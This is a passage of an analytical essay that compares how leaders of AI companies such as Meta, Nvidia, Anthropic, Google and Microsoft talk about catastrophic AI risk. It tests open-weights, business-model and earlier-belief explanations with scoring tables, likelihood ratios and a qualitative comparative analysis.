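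xAI is a harder case for the explanation. In March 2024 it published the weights of Grok-1, when it had no stronger model on public offer. Seven months later Musk was still warning of catastrophe. Publishing hadn't made him dismissive, and fear hadn't stopped him from publishing. His quarrel with OpenAI probably mattered more than either, because he had sued the company about two weeks earlier, partly for abandoning openness. In August 2025 xAI also published Grok 2.5, but by then it was selling the newer Grok 4.

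Z.ai fits the open-weights explanation least well. Open release is central to its strategy, and Lambert ranks its GLM-5.3 ahead of Muse Spark Open. Yet its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence. Signing a statement takes little effort, but if dependence on open weights forced leaders to dismiss the danger, Zhang would not have signed.

### Companies that dismiss or keep quiet

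Amazon and Microsoft mostly sell access to closed models, their own or their partners', although Microsoft has released the weights of some small models. Neither company had much of an open-release strategy to protect when Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried", or when Amazon's Andy Jassy wrote a long memo on AI without mentioning catastrophe. They could still have an interest in open models, because cloud companies profit when customers rent computers to run them, and both offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it. But Google also offered it that day, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, warns of catastrophe, so that interest alone doesn't explain who dismisses the risk.

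Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models because anyone who runs a free model needs hardware, and Nvidia sells most of that hardware. Jensen Huang's dismissals fit the open-weights explanation, but he would lose from a slowdown even if every developer kept its weights private. We would expect his dismissals from Nvidia's hardware sales alone, so its open models add very little to the explanation.

Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, found that during the September argument Western frontier developers favoured a slowdown, while supporters of open weights were "far less keen". That description fits Meta and Nvidia. Martindale also lists the Chinese authorities among those who dismissed the fears. This makes the positions of Chinese developers harder to interpret, because a company in Beijing or Hangzhou may be following officials rather than its own release strategy.

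DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that closed models give only a temporary advantage and that publishing helps attract talented people. He might be silent about catastrophe to protect that strategy, but he might equally be obeying the Chinese government.

Mistral is the best evidence for this explanation. It is much poorer than the American developers and has used open weights to set itself apart from them. Its leaders dismiss the danger, but its business model doesn't explain why. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. Taken at face value, this is an opinion about the technology, and someone who held it would see little reason not to publish. Lambert notes that Mistral announced a strong new model, Mistral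 Large 4, in October 2026 without yet releasing its weights. If Mistral starts keeping its best models private and Mensch still dismisses the danger, the case for reverse causation will be stronger.

### Open or closed, warn or dismiss

The best year for comparing the companies is 2025, the last year in which Meta's strongest available models were open. In the table, a company counts as open if it published its best or nearly best models, and a leader counts as warning if he scored a 3 or 4. Mensch's placement is based on his 2024 remark and the AI Safety Index.

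| | Leader warned | Leader dismissed or said little |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | Z.ai (Zhang) | Meta (Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Huang), Mistral (Mensch), DeepSeek (Liang), Alibaba Cloud |
| **Closed weights** | Anthropic (Amodei), OpenAI (Altman), Google DeepMind (Hassabis), xAI (Musk) | Google (Pichai), Microsoft (Nadella), Amazon (Jassy) |

One of the six leaders with open models warned, against four of the seven with closed ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be luck. If someone dealt the five warnings out at random among the thirteen leaders, the open row would get one or none about 18% of the time:

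(21 + 210) / 1,287 ≈ 0.18

Here 1,287 is the number of ways to choose which five of the thirteen leaders warn. In 21 of them no leader in the open row warns, and in 210 exactly one does. The true uncertainty is larger, because the leaders influence each other and some of the scores are doubtful. Mistral and Alibaba also kept some of their best models private in 2025. If both are moved to the closed row, the warnings come from one of the four open companies and four of the nine closed ones, which is hardly a pattern.

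However, the right-hand column mixes two kinds of behaviour. Huang and Mensch, who rejected the danger outright, both run companies that publish weights. Yann LeCun's employer also published weights while he was calling the fears nonsense. Pichai, Nadella and Jassy mostly avoided the subject that year. Open weights may therefore explain who argues against the warnings better than they explain who issues them. A company that wants to keep publishing has to answer people who say its models are too dangerous to release, while a company with closed models can ignore the question. Nadella's 2023 remark is the obvious exception, if he meant it as a dismissal.

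## Do leaders' earlier beliefs explain the difference?

Mark Zuckerberg dismissed fears of an AI takeover in February 2016, seven years before Meta released its first Llama model. Releasing open-weight models may have given him a reason to keep that opinion, but he formed it earlier. Similarly, the leaders who warn of catastrophe may have thought AI was dangerous before they started their companies, when they had little to gain by saying so.

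The obvious test is to compare what leaders say now with what they said before they had an AI product to sell. A strict test would need statements from people with no stake in AI. Hardly any exist, because journalists rarely ask people about AI unless they already work on it or have money in it. In practice, we have to compare statements people made when they had a small stake with those they made when they had a large one, and ask which opinion the small stake gave them an incentive to express.

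### Six early statements

Shane Legg gave an interview to the website LessWrong in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked about the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. That scores a 4. The interviewer introduced him through his academic work and didn't mention the company. Legg also worried that if mainstream researchers became alarmed, companies and governments might start an arms race, which suggests he wasn't trying to alarm them.

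Part of Legg's view is older than DeepMind. He told Time in 2023 that more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, he had first predicted that human-level AI would arrive in about 2028. But that prediction was about timing, and someone can expect powerful AI soon without expecting it to kill people.

Elon Musk began warning about AI in 2014. In August he recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that outthink people, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) takes its title from a remark he made at the same event. Musk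 also scores a 4.

Musk had some money in AI companies, including DeepMind. According to Silicon UK, he said he was "keeping an eye on what's going on" and didn't expect to profit, though we have only his word for that. His larger financial interest was Tesla, which would soon need AI for self-driving cars and so had little to gain from the regulatory oversight of AI that he called for at MIT.

Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, when he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015. He called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He explained that a machine pursuing some other goal might kill humans without malice, as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. He also wrote that humanity's survival "may not be possible." The post is another 4 and the bleakest of the early statements.

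Dario Amodei's early record is milder than his reputation suggests. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for moving a box. In the introduction, they wrote that they expected AI to be "overwhelmingly beneficial" and that bringing up superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". The paper is not an early warning of catastrophe, and it scores a 1.

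Two months later, when he was at OpenAI, Amodei told Conn (2016) a little more in *Transcript*. He had read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and thought humanity might eventually face the extreme scenarios they described, but he wanted to work on problems he could test now. He also thought Bostrom's scenarios would come about through the paper's modest problems occurring in a system more powerful than people. These remarks support a 3 with a question mark. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) likewise describes him as a researcher "concerned about AI risk".

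In the second of his 2015 posts, Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Amodei. That doesn't mean Amodei endorsed the post, but it shows that he was taking part in this discussion before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

In 2016 the German publisher Mathias Döpfner asked Zuckerberg whether Musk's fear of AI was valid or hysterical, and Zuckerberg replied, "I think it is more hysterical." The remark is usually misquoted. Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* presents "hysterical" as Zuckerberg's own description, but the exchange reproduced on the Italian blog mantellini.it (2016) shows that Döpfner used the word first. Zuckerberg's reason, in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, was that machines serve people by default "unless we really mess something up". Bostrom would say the whole worry is that we might. The remark scores a 0. Fox Business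 also pointed out that AI was already central to Facebook's plans, so Zuckerberg's opinion wasn't disinterested.

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, called the idea of a "general AI overlord" killing or subjugating everyone "overhyped" at a 2018 forum, according to Beebom's *Bezos Contradicts Gates, Musk*. CIO Dive reported that he was concerned about autonomous weapons. His score is 0 because he dismissed the overlord scenario, with a question mark because of his concern about weapons.

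| Speaker | Year | Stake at the time | Early score | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | Co-founder of DeepMind, which had no product yet | 4 | – (signed the 2023 extinction statement) |
| Musk | 2014 | Small AI investments; Tesla needed AI | 4 | 4 |
| Altman | 2015 | Invested in start-ups; OpenAI was ten months away | 4 | 1? |
| Amodei | 2016 | Employee of Google, then OpenAI | 1 (paper), 3? (interview) | 4 |
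| Zuckerberg | 2016 | Facebook relied on AI | 0 | Between 1 and 3? |
| Bezos | 2018 | Ran Amazon | 0? | – |

Only Altman has changed sides. This is decent support for the earlier-beliefs explanation, with two reservations. The first is that these statements survived because they were memorable. Satya Nadella, Sundar Pichai and Andy Jassy left no comparable statements from those years and still say little, so their cases would fit any explanation.

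The other reservation is that the explanation predicts which leaders will worry more than others, but not how much they will worry. Amodei has grown much more alarmed since 2016, and Zuckerberg has gone from using the phrase "more hysterical" to writing in August 2026 that AI might put humanity in peril. Both became more worried, as one would expect if they were watching the technology improve.

The early warnings are better evidence of sincerity than recent ones in one respect, because they made the speaker look strange. Legg used to raise the subject with job applicants at DeepMind, and he told Time that many people found it "completely bonkers". As late as 2018, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. A company trying to recruit those scientists had good reason to avoid the topic. Amodei also had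 evidence that a calm tone was better received. He told Conn that the press and the field had both liked his paper, and Etzioni had praised it.

### Dinner at Zuckerberg's house

The best evidence of what anyone said in private comes from a dinner on 19 November 2014, less than four weeks after Musk's appearance at MIT. Metz (2018) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that Zuckerberg thought Musk was being alarmist and invited him to his home in Palo Alto. Two researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives also attended. They tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong, but he told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

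Metz got that line from Yann LeCun, who ran the laboratory. LeCun disagreed with Musk and worked for the host, so he had no obvious reason to make Musk sound sincere. Nobody at the table was a customer, a reporter or a likely investor in Musk's companies, so if Musk was only pretending to be afraid, he could have stopped for the evening.

Zuckerberg's motive is less certain. The worry about lawmakers that Lovely cites comes from Metz's later book, *Genius Makers*. The 2018 article doesn't mention this motive and describes only an argument about whether Musk was right. Neither man would discuss the dinner in detail, so the claim about lawmakers rests on one journalist's reporting.

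If Metz is right, Zuckerberg thought in 2014 that talk of dangerous AI would bring regulation and that regulation would hurt. The capture version of the hype hypothesis predicts the opposite for a big established company like Facebook. This belief would also have given Zuckerberg a motive for calling the fear hysterical two years later.

Zuckerberg's disbelief can be sincere even though he has a motive for it. Someone who thinks a fear is silly will be especially annoyed if it leads to new laws. In 2017 he said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible", because panic could deprive the public of the benefits of self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Both had apparently expressed the same views earlier in private, over dinner.

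### Was Altman already planning OpenAI?

A sceptic should distrust Altman's 2015 posts more than the other early statements, because he co-founded OpenAI that December. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that before the founding they told both Altman and Musk that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They don't date the conversation, so it is unclear how far the plan had developed by February.

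In the second post, Altman asked the American government to regulate superhuman AI through a new agency. He wanted rules that would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up the good ones, and "lots of funding" for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research. This policy would have been very convenient for a laboratory devoted to safe AI, like the one he was about to start. In June, he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). He had just invested in a company doing safety research, and he thought President Obama should spend perhaps $100 billion on such work.

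But much of what the second post proposed would have hindered a founder. Altman wanted companies to show regulators what their systems could do, and suggested that beyond a certain point they should develop them only on computers with no connection to the outside world. He also thought superhuman AI was probably decades away, a forecast that would not have helped him raise money. The posts seem to be the work of someone who was frightened and also saw an opportunity. They support the hype hypothesis only if he saw the opportunity before he became frightened.

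Even if Altman meant every word in 2015, his beliefs then can't explain why he softened his tone later. He may have sincerely become more hopeful because real models behaved better than he had feared. Legg also became hopeful, though he still took the danger seriously. He told Time in 2023 that there was a 70% chance of solving, by 2028, the technical problem of making powerful AI behave as intended, partly because some difficulties that early researchers had predicted turned out to be manageable.

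Alternatively, Altman's beliefs may have drifted towards what was good for OpenAI, without his ever deciding to lie. This is probably the most serious objection to treating early statements as a guide to present ones, because a leader can be sincere both times and still have changed his mind for commercial reasons. But to explain why leaders differ, this account has to predict which way commercial interest will move their beliefs. Amodei runs a company with almost the same source of income, and his stake has also grown enormously, yet he has become more alarmed. Either the two men's interests differ in some way their accounts don't show, or something besides interest is changing the views of at least one of them.

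### People who changed employer

When executives change employers, their history stays the same, but the business model and release policy they work under change. If tone depends on the company, they should start to sound like their new colleagues.

Mustafa Suleyman is the best evidence that leaders' earlier beliefs matter. He founded DeepMind with Legg and Demis Hassabis, then ran Inflection AI, where he signed the extinction statement. Inflection sold little besides AI, so its business model could explain his signature. That explanation fits less well with the fact that he was still warning about loss of control in September 2026, after he had moved to Microsoft, which earns nearly all its money in other ways.

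However, Microsoft knew Suleyman's views when it hired him. A company that couldn't tolerate them would have hired someone else, so we can't learn from his move what happens when a worried executive joins a hostile company. We also have no statement of his views from before 2010, when he did not yet have a stake in AI.

LeCun moved in the other direction, from a large company to a small one. Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs* (2026) reports that he left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs with a seed round of $1.03 billion. He was still dismissive the following May. Angelo's *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (2026) quotes him worrying about high school students who were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and "basically cause human extinction". He treated that belief as the source of the harm. Most of the interview was about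 jobs, so the 0 is uncertain.

LeCun still has an interest in dismissing the danger after leaving Meta, since AMI Labs competes with language models. But that interest has changed, from avoiding regulation in 2014 to defending open weights in 2023 and promoting a rival technology now. He could have served all three interests in turn, but it is simpler to suppose that he thinks the fear is wrong. He also has a history of underestimating AI, even when only his reputation was at stake. Metz recalls that two weeks before DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, which beat a professional player at the board game Go, LeCun said such a machine was unlikely to exist.

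LeCun raised a billion dollars for a new AI company without suggesting that AI might kill people, which is some evidence against the investor version of the hype hypothesis. Bezos, who co-founded the AI company Prometheus, is a similar case. Fortune's *AI is going to create a labor shortage* (2026) described him as optimistic in June. His remarks can't be scored because they were about work, not catastrophe, but he had an opportunity to raise fears about AI if he thought that would attract money.

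Alexandr Wang's move to Meta is harder to interpret. When he co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" in early 2025, he ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers and also worked for the American military. The paper treated advanced AI as a matter of national security, which suited that business. He joined Meta a few months later. Meta's safety framework has since moved closer to what he had written, though California's disclosure law could be the reason.

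Wang, who worried in his paper about rogue actors, has overseen the release of Muse Spark Open, which rogue actors can download. He may think this model is far from dangerous enough to matter, in which case he hasn't contradicted himself. Or he may have adapted his position to suit his new employer. A clear statement from him about where open release should stop would help decide between these explanations, but his promise that Meta was still committed to open source doesn't include one.

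Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, is an exception because he had no early belief in the danger. Time reports that he had thought Legg's forecast "pretty crazy" until 2023, when he abruptly changed his mind and predicted human-level AI within five to twenty years. He left Google that May and said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider how it affected the company.

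So a person's view can change late and quickly, and Hinton's earlier beliefs don't help explain his later view. His reason for leaving also implies that working for a company can keep people quieter than they would like, if only because they feel responsible for it. But before the end of that month, Hassabis, Legg and several other Google executives had signed the one-sentence extinction statement and kept their jobs.

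### Two voices in one company

Colleagues at the same AI company share its business model, release policy, lawyers and shareholders, so none of these can by itself explain why they disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

At Google, Hassabis's views have been fairly steady. In 2018 he told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He said the threat hadn't arrived, but that researchers should use the quiet years to prepare for "when things get serious". His support for a slowdown in 2026 would fit that view if he thought the quiet years were over.

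Pichai's views may be closer to Hassabis's than his speeches suggest. When *60 Minutes* asked him about AI's downsides in April 2023, he said that at some point humanity "loses control of the technology it's developing". The narrator then described the problem of control as one of disinformation and fake images, so it isn't clear what Pichai meant. This answer and his later one to Lex Fridman suggest that he will admit to the danger if asked but prefers to talk about something else. If so, he and Hassabis differ mostly in what they volunteer, and their jobs could explain that. Pichai has to speak for the advertising business, and Hassabis runs a laboratory that he founded to build human-level AI.

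Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed the extinction statement, while Nadella said he wasn't worried, even though the company's large stake in OpenAI was the same for all three. By 2018, Bill Gates, who founded Microsoft and was still on its board, had expressed concern about machines more intelligent than people, so both opinions have been present among Microsoft's leaders for some time.

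In both companies the technical leaders warned and the chief executive didn't, which looks more like an effect of their jobs than of their earlier beliefs. Meta is the counterexample, because its chief scientist was more dismissive than its chief executive, and nothing about the job of chief scientist explains that. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had a similar disagreement. Andrew Ng, its best-known scientist, compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, while Amodei, who worked there before joining Google, was reading Bostrom.

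A cynic could answer that large companies benefit from sending two messages, one to reassure customers and one to attract researchers who worry about safety. This might explain Google's behavior, but it explains Meta's poorly, because the person at Meta whom researchers listened to most was telling them that their worries were nonsense.

A leader may also believe that AI could end humanity and not warn about it. According to several second-hand accounts, Google's co-founder Larry Page has said in private that superintelligent machines would be the next step in evolution, and that trying to prevent them from replacing people is "speciesist". If these accounts are accurate, he expects something that most people would call a catastrophe and doesn't warn of it because he doesn't mind. In testimony on openparliament.ca, David Krueger said that some people in the industry want machines to replace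 people.

### Believers choose their companies

Beliefs and business models are hard to separate because people choose where to work. Someone who thinks AI will soon be smarter than any human has reason both to build a company around it and to fear it. Companies that sell only AI will therefore have many people who fear it, even if selling AI does not cause that fear.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. In it, 20 of 100 technology leaders believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Ten of those 20 run companies that sell only AI, as do 4 of the other 80. At both kinds of company, 80% of the believers warn of catastrophe, and nobody else does.

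- **Companies that sell only AI:** 14 leaders, of whom 8 warn, or 57%.
- **Other companies:** 86 leaders, of whom 8 warn, or 9%.

In this example, business model has no effect on what anyone says, yet leaders of specialised companies are about six times as likely to warn of catastrophe. So comparing companies' financial accounts with their leaders' statements would make income look like a strong cause.

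There was a good deal of this sorting in practice. Six people wrote the 2016 paper on AI accidents. One of them, John Schulman, co-founded OpenAI, and two others, Amodei and Chris Olah, co-founded Anthropic. Legg used conversations with applicants to test whether they were comfortable thinking about AI far beyond what existed, so the sorting at DeepMind came from the company as well as from the people who applied. People also pick up beliefs after they join. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told Time that talking to Legg had made her worry about her children's future, and she later signed the extinction statement. She may well have got the worry from her company, but she didn't adopt it because it was good for sales.

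In the invented example, 80% of believers warn in either kind of company, so comparing only believers would show that the kind of company doesn't affect whether they warn. Musk before he started xAI, Scott and Horvitz at Microsoft, and Suleyman after he joined Microsoft all believed in the danger and warned of it, though they didn't depend on sales of their own models. Arthur Mensch at Mistral depends on selling AI, but he doesn't believe in the danger and dismisses it. In each of these cases, whether the person warns matches his belief about the danger, not his dependence on selling AI.

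The main evidence that these leaders believe in the danger is that they have warned about it. An executive at Amazon or Nvidia who privately expects a catastrophe but doesn't mention it would look the same as one who never thinks about it. If many executives are staying silent in this way, business model matters a great deal, because it determines which believers speak. Only private evidence can identify the silent ones, and there is very little of it: LeCun's memory of a dinner, second-hand stories about Page, and emails released in lawsuits between these leaders.

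## Putting the evidence together: a worked test

Private evidence is so scarce that a test has to rely mostly on what companies say in public. The table classifies each company as warning or not warning. A company counts as warning if one of its leaders, or its official documents, scored a 3 or 4 (admitting loss of control or naming extinction) in at least two of the four periods before September 2026. The same leader has to reach that score in both periods, so that one signature can't decide a company's classification. If the rule combined scores from different leaders, Microsoft would count as warning because of Eric Horvitz's score for 2023 and Mustafa Suleyman's for 2025.

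Amazon's earlier scores rested on very little evidence, but two later statements add some. In mid-September a spokesperson said that developers should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, though Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) noted that the company stopped short of calling for a slowdown. In October Andy Jassy appeared on a podcast run by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to the edited Chinese transcript in Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), he said it was better to worry about cybersecurity than about more outlandish scenarios such as AI destroying humanity. His exact wording is uncertain because the transcript was translated and edited. A scorer could defend anything from 0 to 2, but no score in that range would make Amazon a company that warns.

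| Company | Warned before September 2026? | Business model predicts a warning? | Open weights predict a warning? | Earlier beliefs predict a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes, through DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes, through Musk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes | No early record |
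| Nvidia | No | No | No | No early record |
| Amazon | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Correct** | | **6 of 8** | **6 of 8** | **6 of 6** |

A "yes" in the open weights column means only that the company keeps its best models private and so has less reason to deny the danger. The advertising version of the hype hypothesis predicts "yes" in every row and is right in four of the eight.

Six correct out of eight is weak evidence, because tossing a coin for each company would do at least that well about 14% of the time. The earlier-beliefs column has no misses, and assigning four warnings at random among the six companies with an early record would match it only one time in 15. That match would be stronger evidence if someone had filled in the column before seeing which companies warned. The Amazon entry also depends on a single 2018 remark by Jeff Bezos, who no longer runs the company.

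### The advertising version in numbers

A likelihood ratio can show how badly the record fits the advertising version. The probabilities here are only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often companies would warn if warnings sold AI. Suppose the advertising version makes each company warn with probability 0.8, while a rival view says that each is as likely to warn as not. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight companies warn, so the probability of exactly four warnings is:

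- **Advertising:** 70 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁴ = 70 × 0.4096 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.046
- **Rival view:** 70 × 0.5⁸ = 70 / 256 ≈ 0.273

The record is about six times as probable under the rival view as under the advertising version (0.273 / 0.046). Someone who started out thinking the two views were equally likely should now give the advertising version about a 14% chance, and someone who started out 80% sure of it should drop to about 40%.

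Now rescore Microsoft as warning. The case for doing so is reasonable. Besides what Satya Nadella said in September about human control, Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* has him backing stronger safeguards. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes Suleyman on a possible "catastrophic threat to human civilization", although he was arguing about whether to treat AI as conscious. There are 56 ways to choose five companies out of eight:

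- **Advertising:** 56 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2³ = 56 × 0.32768 × 0.008 ≈ 0.147
- **Rival view:** 56 × 0.5⁸ = 56 / 256 ≈ 0.219

The ratio falls to about 1.5, which should barely change anyone's view. Each company that doesn't warn multiplies the ratio by 2.5 (0.5 / 0.2), and each company that warns multiplies it by 0.625 (0.5 / 0.8), so changing one "no" to a "yes" divides the ratio by four.

### Other ways to score the companies

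Like Microsoft, xAI and Meta are doubtful cases. xAI counts as warning only because of Elon Musk. Meta doesn't count as warning, but its 2026 safety framework and Mark Zuckerberg's August essay could each support a score of 3.

The most generous scoring would count any company that has published a policy for managing severe risks from its most powerful models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including all eight companies in the table.

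| Scoring choice | Companies warning | Probability if advertising | Probability on rival view | Which view gains, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score xAI by its documents | 3 | 0.009 | 0.219 | Rival, 24 times |
| Original table | 4 | 0.046 | 0.273 | Rival, 6 times |
| Microsoft warns | 5 | 0.147 | 0.219 | Rival, 1.5 times |
| Microsoft and Meta warn | 6 | 0.294 | 0.109 | Advertising, 2.7 times |
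| Count every safety policy | 8 | 0.168 | 0.004 | Advertising, 43 times |

The bottom row deserves little weight. A document that California law requires a company to publish is poor evidence that the company uses fear to sell its products. Nvidia has a risk policy, but its chief executive goes on television to call the danger imaginary, and customers are much more likely to hear him than to read the policy. The rows for three to six companies, however, all use scores that a careful person could defend, and the view that gains support differs among them.

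The answer is just as sensitive to the invented probabilities. Four of the eight companies warn, and the rival view gives each company a 0.5 probability of warning. The ratio against advertising is about 60 if the advertising version puts that probability at 0.9, about 2 at 0.7, and only 1.2 at 0.6. A critic who thinks that fear sells but that most executives are too cautious to use it is proposing something like 0.6, so the record is barely evidence against the critic's view. The rival view also fits well partly by luck, because 0.5 is the probability that best fits four out of eight. With the advertising probability at 0.8, the ratio is about 6, but it would be about 3 if the rival probability were 0.3.

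The brand differentiation version, in which companies warn to look more careful than their rivals, predicts a split, so these numbers are only weak evidence against it. Suppose each company warns with probability 0.4 under this version, which means about three of the eight would warn. The probability of exactly four warnings is then 0.232, compared with 0.273 under the rival view, a ratio of 1.2 in the rival view's favor. Rescoring Microsoft as a company that warns raises the ratio to 1.8. Microsoft's change of tone therefore makes the advertising version more believable and the differentiation version slightly less so.

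### Companies that follow one another

All the calculations so far treat the eight companies' positions as independent, which they clearly aren't. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis posted their agreement with Dario Amodei on the day his essay came out, so their four positions are closer to one event than to four independent judgments.

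The companies also share people and money. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic just before the essay, had previously worked at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amazon owns part of Anthropic. Huxiu reports that Amazon also offers OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, and that OpenAI has promised to buy several gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's own chips.

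The companies that don't warn may be copying each other too. At Dreamforce, Quiroz-Gutierrez heard Jensen Huang call the choice between speed and safe products "a false choice". A few days later, Amazon's spokesperson told Reuters, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety". The similarity is only weak evidence of copying, because many executives would say something like this without having heard Huang.

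A formula from survey research gives a rough idea of how much dependence matters. If every pair of companies has the same correlation r, then n companies provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.14, eight companies are equivalent to about four independent ones. Two warnings out of four have a probability of 0.154 under advertising and 0.375 under the rival view, so the ratio drops from 6 to about 2.4. If Microsoft were rescored as well, the ratio would be about 1.2.

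That calculation assumes the companies are all connected to the same degree. Suppose instead that the four companies that warn count as one case because their leaders come from one small circle. Musk helped to found OpenAI and had invested in DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. If the other four companies are independent, there are five cases and one warning, and the ratio against advertising rises to 24. If instead the four quiet companies count as one case, four cases out of five warn, and the ratio is 2.6 in favour of advertising. The small-circle explanation seems to me better supported, because those ties are documented, while the evidence of copying among the other companies is one similar sentence. Still, dependence can either strengthen or weaken the evidence, and we would have to know who influenced whom to say which has happened.

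### Why eight companies can't separate three explanations

Explanations based on business model, open weights and earlier beliefs all predict that Anthropic and OpenAI warn of catastrophe and that Meta does not. So these companies, which people argue about most, don't help us choose between the three explanations. Nvidia helps almost as little, because business model and open weights make the same prediction about it, and we have no early statement from Huang to show what he believed.

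That leaves four companies. Google and xAI count against business model, which predicts that neither warns. Amazon and Microsoft count against open weights, since both mostly keep their best models private and neither warned before September. Each pair of explanations therefore disagrees about very little:

- **Business model and earlier beliefs** differ only over Google and xAI.
- **Open weights and earlier beliefs** differ only over Amazon, because Nadella has no early record.
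- **Business model and open weights** differ over all four, and each is right about two.

Each row depends on a scoring decision. Google's answer would change if Sundar Pichai spoke for the company instead of Hassabis. For xAI, the scorer has to decide whether an AI company inside a rocket company depends on selling AI. If xAI's separate business counted, business model would correctly predict that xAI warns and would have seven hits.

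Microsoft should be the most useful test case, because its answer changed while its sources of income stayed much the same. If we count it as now warning of catastrophe, the business-model explanation drops to five correct predictions and the open-weights explanation rises to seven. The prediction from earlier beliefs depends on whether Nadella or Suleyman represents the company. A defender of that explanation will pick Suleyman, who was already worried when he arrived, but should have picked him before September, when the choice would have looked like a mistake.

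Amazon is the better test case for now, because neither the advertising version of the hype hypothesis nor the open-weights explanation easily accounts for its failure to warn. If Jassy really called the scenario outlandish in October, Amazon is even harder to explain, because he is an exception to the tendency for outright dismissals to come from companies that publish weights.

### Looking for combinations

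Perhaps a company warns of catastrophe only when several factors are present together. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a method for finding such combinations. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, Rubinson and Ragin (2025) explain that researchers sort cases into types by their conditions, then check whether cases of the same type have the same outcome. Researchers mostly use QCA for 10 to 50 cases, but it also works for fewer if they know the cases well.

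Three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible types of company. Here, a company whose leader has no early record counts as "no" under early worry.

| Depends on selling its own models | Keeps its best models private | Leader worried early | Companies | Warned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI | Both |
| No | Yes | Yes | Google, xAI | Both |
| No | Yes | No | Microsoft, Amazon | Neither |
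| No | No | No | Meta, Nvidia | Neither |
| Four other combinations | | | None | Unknown |

QCA simplifies the table by comparing types that have the same outcome and differ in one condition. Anthropic and OpenAI differ from Google and xAI only in how they earn money, and all four warn. QCA therefore removes business model as a condition, and the result is that companies warn if they both keep their best models private and have a leader who worried early.

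None of the eight companies combines open weights with a leader who worried early, so whether private models belong in the recipe depends on what we assume such a company would do. If it would warn, the recipe shrinks to early worry alone; otherwise, private models stay in. QCA researchers call combinations with no cases "remainders", and Rubinson and Ragin leave it to the researcher to decide which assumptions about them are reasonable. Z.ai favours the shorter recipe, because it publishes its weights and has a chief executive, Zhang Peng, who warns. But we don't know what he thought before he had a stake.

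The method can also test whether a condition is necessary. All four companies that warn keep their best models private, so among these eight, privacy looks necessary for warning. It isn't sufficient, since only four of the six companies with private models warn. Adding Z.ai to the table would show that privacy isn't necessary either.

Rescoring Microsoft creates what QCA calls a contradiction, because Microsoft and Amazon are the same type but now behave differently. Only half the cases of that type warn, far below the 80% consistency that Rubinson and Ragin treat as a minimum for organisations. They advise going back to the cases to check whether one was misclassified or a condition was left out. An easy fix is to classify Microsoft as having had a worried leader since it hired Suleyman, which would group it with Google and xAI. That may be right, but it means choosing the classification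 to fit the outcome. With eight companies and enough freedom of this kind, somebody could find a tidy recipe in random data.

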